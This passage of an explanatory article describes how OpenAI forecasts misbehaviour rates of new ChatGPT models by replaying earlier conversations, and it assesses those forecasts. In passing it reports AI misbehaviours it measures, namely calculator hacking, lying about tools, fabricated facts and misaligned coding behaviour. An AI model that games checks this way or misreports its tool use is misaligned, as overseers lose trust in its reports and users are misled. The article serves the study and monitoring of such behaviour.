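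The simulation's median error for GPT-5.4 was also a factor of about 1.5, as large as the typical change it was meant to predict. Part of that error was a consistent bias. For example, simulated harassment was too rare for both models, at 37.6 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. The researchers judged the direction of each change by comparing one simulation with another, which cancels much of this bias.

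The same idea can correct a forecast rate. Multiplying GPT-5.2's measured harassment rate by the simulated ratio gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54. This is much closer to GPT-5.4's measured rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But across the nine kinds of content with published figures, the correction improves five forecasts and worsens four.

### The forecasts of March and the revision of April

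The registered analysis went through three versions.

Williams and colleagues registered the first forecasts on 6 March 2026 and say this was before the release. Vice's *Everything We Know About OpenAI’s New GPT-5.4 Thinking Model* (2026) puts the release on 5 March. The measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after release, which also implies 5 March. Time zones may explain the difference, but it hardly matters because the forecasts were registered before the measurement window opened.

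After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same behaviours, window, scoring rule and tests. The conversations used to measure the outcomes already existed, but no one on the team inspected the outcomes until 21 April. The revised forecasts were therefore outcome-blinded, but they were not made before the release. Outsiders have to trust the team about the blinding, whereas anyone can verify that a forecast came before a release.

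The researchers found two errors after they had seen the outcomes. One was in the code for the Challenging Prompts baseline, and fixing it made that baseline stronger. The other was a copying mistake: they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change baseline look much worse than it was.

Williams and colleagues report the results for all three versions:

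| Version | Better score than no change | p | Better score than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, first forecasts | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, revised forecasts | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The simulation did not significantly beat the no-change baseline in any version. The p-value of 0.006 against Challenging Prompts relied on the faulty baseline. The corrected value is 0.047, just below the usual significance threshold, and Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. The registered hypotheses did not include the correlation of 0.91 or the 12 correct directions out of 13.

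The remaining registered hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies. The audit of real conversations found no new kinds, so the prediction held if the audit catches every new kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is thin. In a retrospective test, the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common.

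The April revision also seems to have made the forecasts more accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, already contained forecasts for the 11 kinds of disallowed content, and eight of them were for a lower rate than the card gave for GPT-5.2. In the later measurements, eight of the 11 rates rose, and the card had predicted the right direction for only four of the 11. On the same basis, the revised forecasts were right for seven. The comparison is rough because the two documents give somewhat different rates for GPT-5.2.

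### Errors from the replay and errors from the traffic

A forecast can miss because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in ChatGPT, or because people used the new model for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This simulation uses the same traffic as the measured rate, so any gap between the two comes from the replay environment. The gap between the simulations on old and new traffic shows the effect of the change in conversation prefixes.

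The two factors multiply. Suppose the measured rate is 20 per 100,000, the replay on new traffic gives 10 and the replay on old traffic gives 12. The environment made the forecast too low by a factor of 2 and the old traffic made it too high by a factor of 1.2, so overall it was too low by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Errors in opposite directions can offset each other, and fixing only one can make a forecast worse.

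For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least 8 of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed this.

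Tool use is harder to reproduce because a coding agent may read files, run commands and send hundreds of requests whose results depend on the state of other systems. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, past responses from similar tools and read-only versions of network services.

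To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Misbehaviour rates were also close to those in real use when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4, which the realism test alone couldn't prove.

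### Before and after, or side by side

OpenAI measured GPT-5.2 from 11 December to 31 January and GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March. Users, news events and school terms also changed during those months, so even a perfect forecast of GPT-5.4's rates would not show how much of the change from GPT-5.2 was due to the new model.

The typical variation in a behaviour's rate was greater during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest differences were between models. OpenAI updated its system prompts during deployments, so some of the variation within a deployment may come from new instructions and some from new conversations.

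The measured rate of hate rose from 17.9 to 39.0 per 100,000, but the before-and-after comparison can't show whether the new model caused all of the increase or only part of it. For example, if GPT-5.2 would have had a rate of 30 on the March conversations, then the change in traffic and settings multiplied the rate by about 1.7, and the new model multiplied it by only 1.3.

OpenAI could find the missing number by randomly assigning some users to GPT-5.2 and others to GPT-5.4 over the same two weeks and grading the replies in both groups. News, holidays and product changes would then affect both groups equally. TechInformed reports that paying users could still select GPT-5.2 Thinking until 5 June 2026, so both models were running at the same time. But comparing their users would not replace random assignment, because those who chose to stay with the old model may well ask it different things.

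The size of such a test depends on how rare the behaviour is. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise like the one in hate, each arm would need about 100,000 replies, each from a different user. Each arm would need about 315,000 to detect the rise in extremism and more than 4 million to detect a rise from 10 to 12 per 100,000, and a model would have to grade all of them.

In a side-by-side test, each model's replies also affect what users write next. The simulation leaves this effect out because it replaces only one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, which suggests that leaving it out made little difference for these behaviours.

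Random assignment would isolate the effect of replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, but not the effect of any one training change. According to the system card, GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high cybersecurity capability, and the company had changed how it trained the model to ask for confirmation when using a computer. Any of the differences between the two models could have raised the rate of hate. The comparison would also involve only one checkpoint of each model, as in Meta's test of AdLlama.

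OpenAI could test a single change by retraining models with and without it, then replaying the same prefixes with both groups. Errors in the replay environment would partly cancel because they affect both groups.

### Failures too rare to forecast

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Forecasts for behaviours just above that rate are also imprecise. If the grader flags two of 200,000 simulated replies, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000, a 30-fold range.

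Finding no cases of a behaviour in a sample only puts an upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is 3 in N replies, a sample of N replies has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. Finding no cases in 1 million replies is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 3 per million. It provides almost no evidence about a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which could happen many times at ChatGPT's scale.

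Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then reweighting the results to match ordinary traffic. This helps only if someone can identify the risky conversations in advance. If a new model has abilities that earlier models lacked, the old conversations may not include the requests that trigger its failures. Testers still need to deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour in such cases.

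### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026) used conversations with GPT-5.4 to forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would violate the harassment policy. The card describes the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. It forecast more fabricated facts, but warned that removing personal details from the conversations might have caused false positives. For coding tasks inside the company, it estimated that GPT-5.5 would be slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, almost entirely in minor ways.

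OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has a section that uses deployment simulation to forecast changes in disallowed content. A system card comes out with the model, so it can contain a forecast but not the outcome. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model produced about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Williams and colleagues' paper checks forecasts against real ChatGPT conversations only up to GPT-5.4.

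Outsiders can make similar forecasts from public conversations, though with larger errors. Sheahan and Carroll did this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), using WildChat, a collection of conversations that users of older ChatGPT models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts from about 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time.

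Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for six behaviours connected with tool use or long tasks, such as lying about tools. These behaviours rarely come up in the short WildChat conversations. Outsiders can make such a forecast before a release, but they depend on the developer to publish the rates needed to check it.
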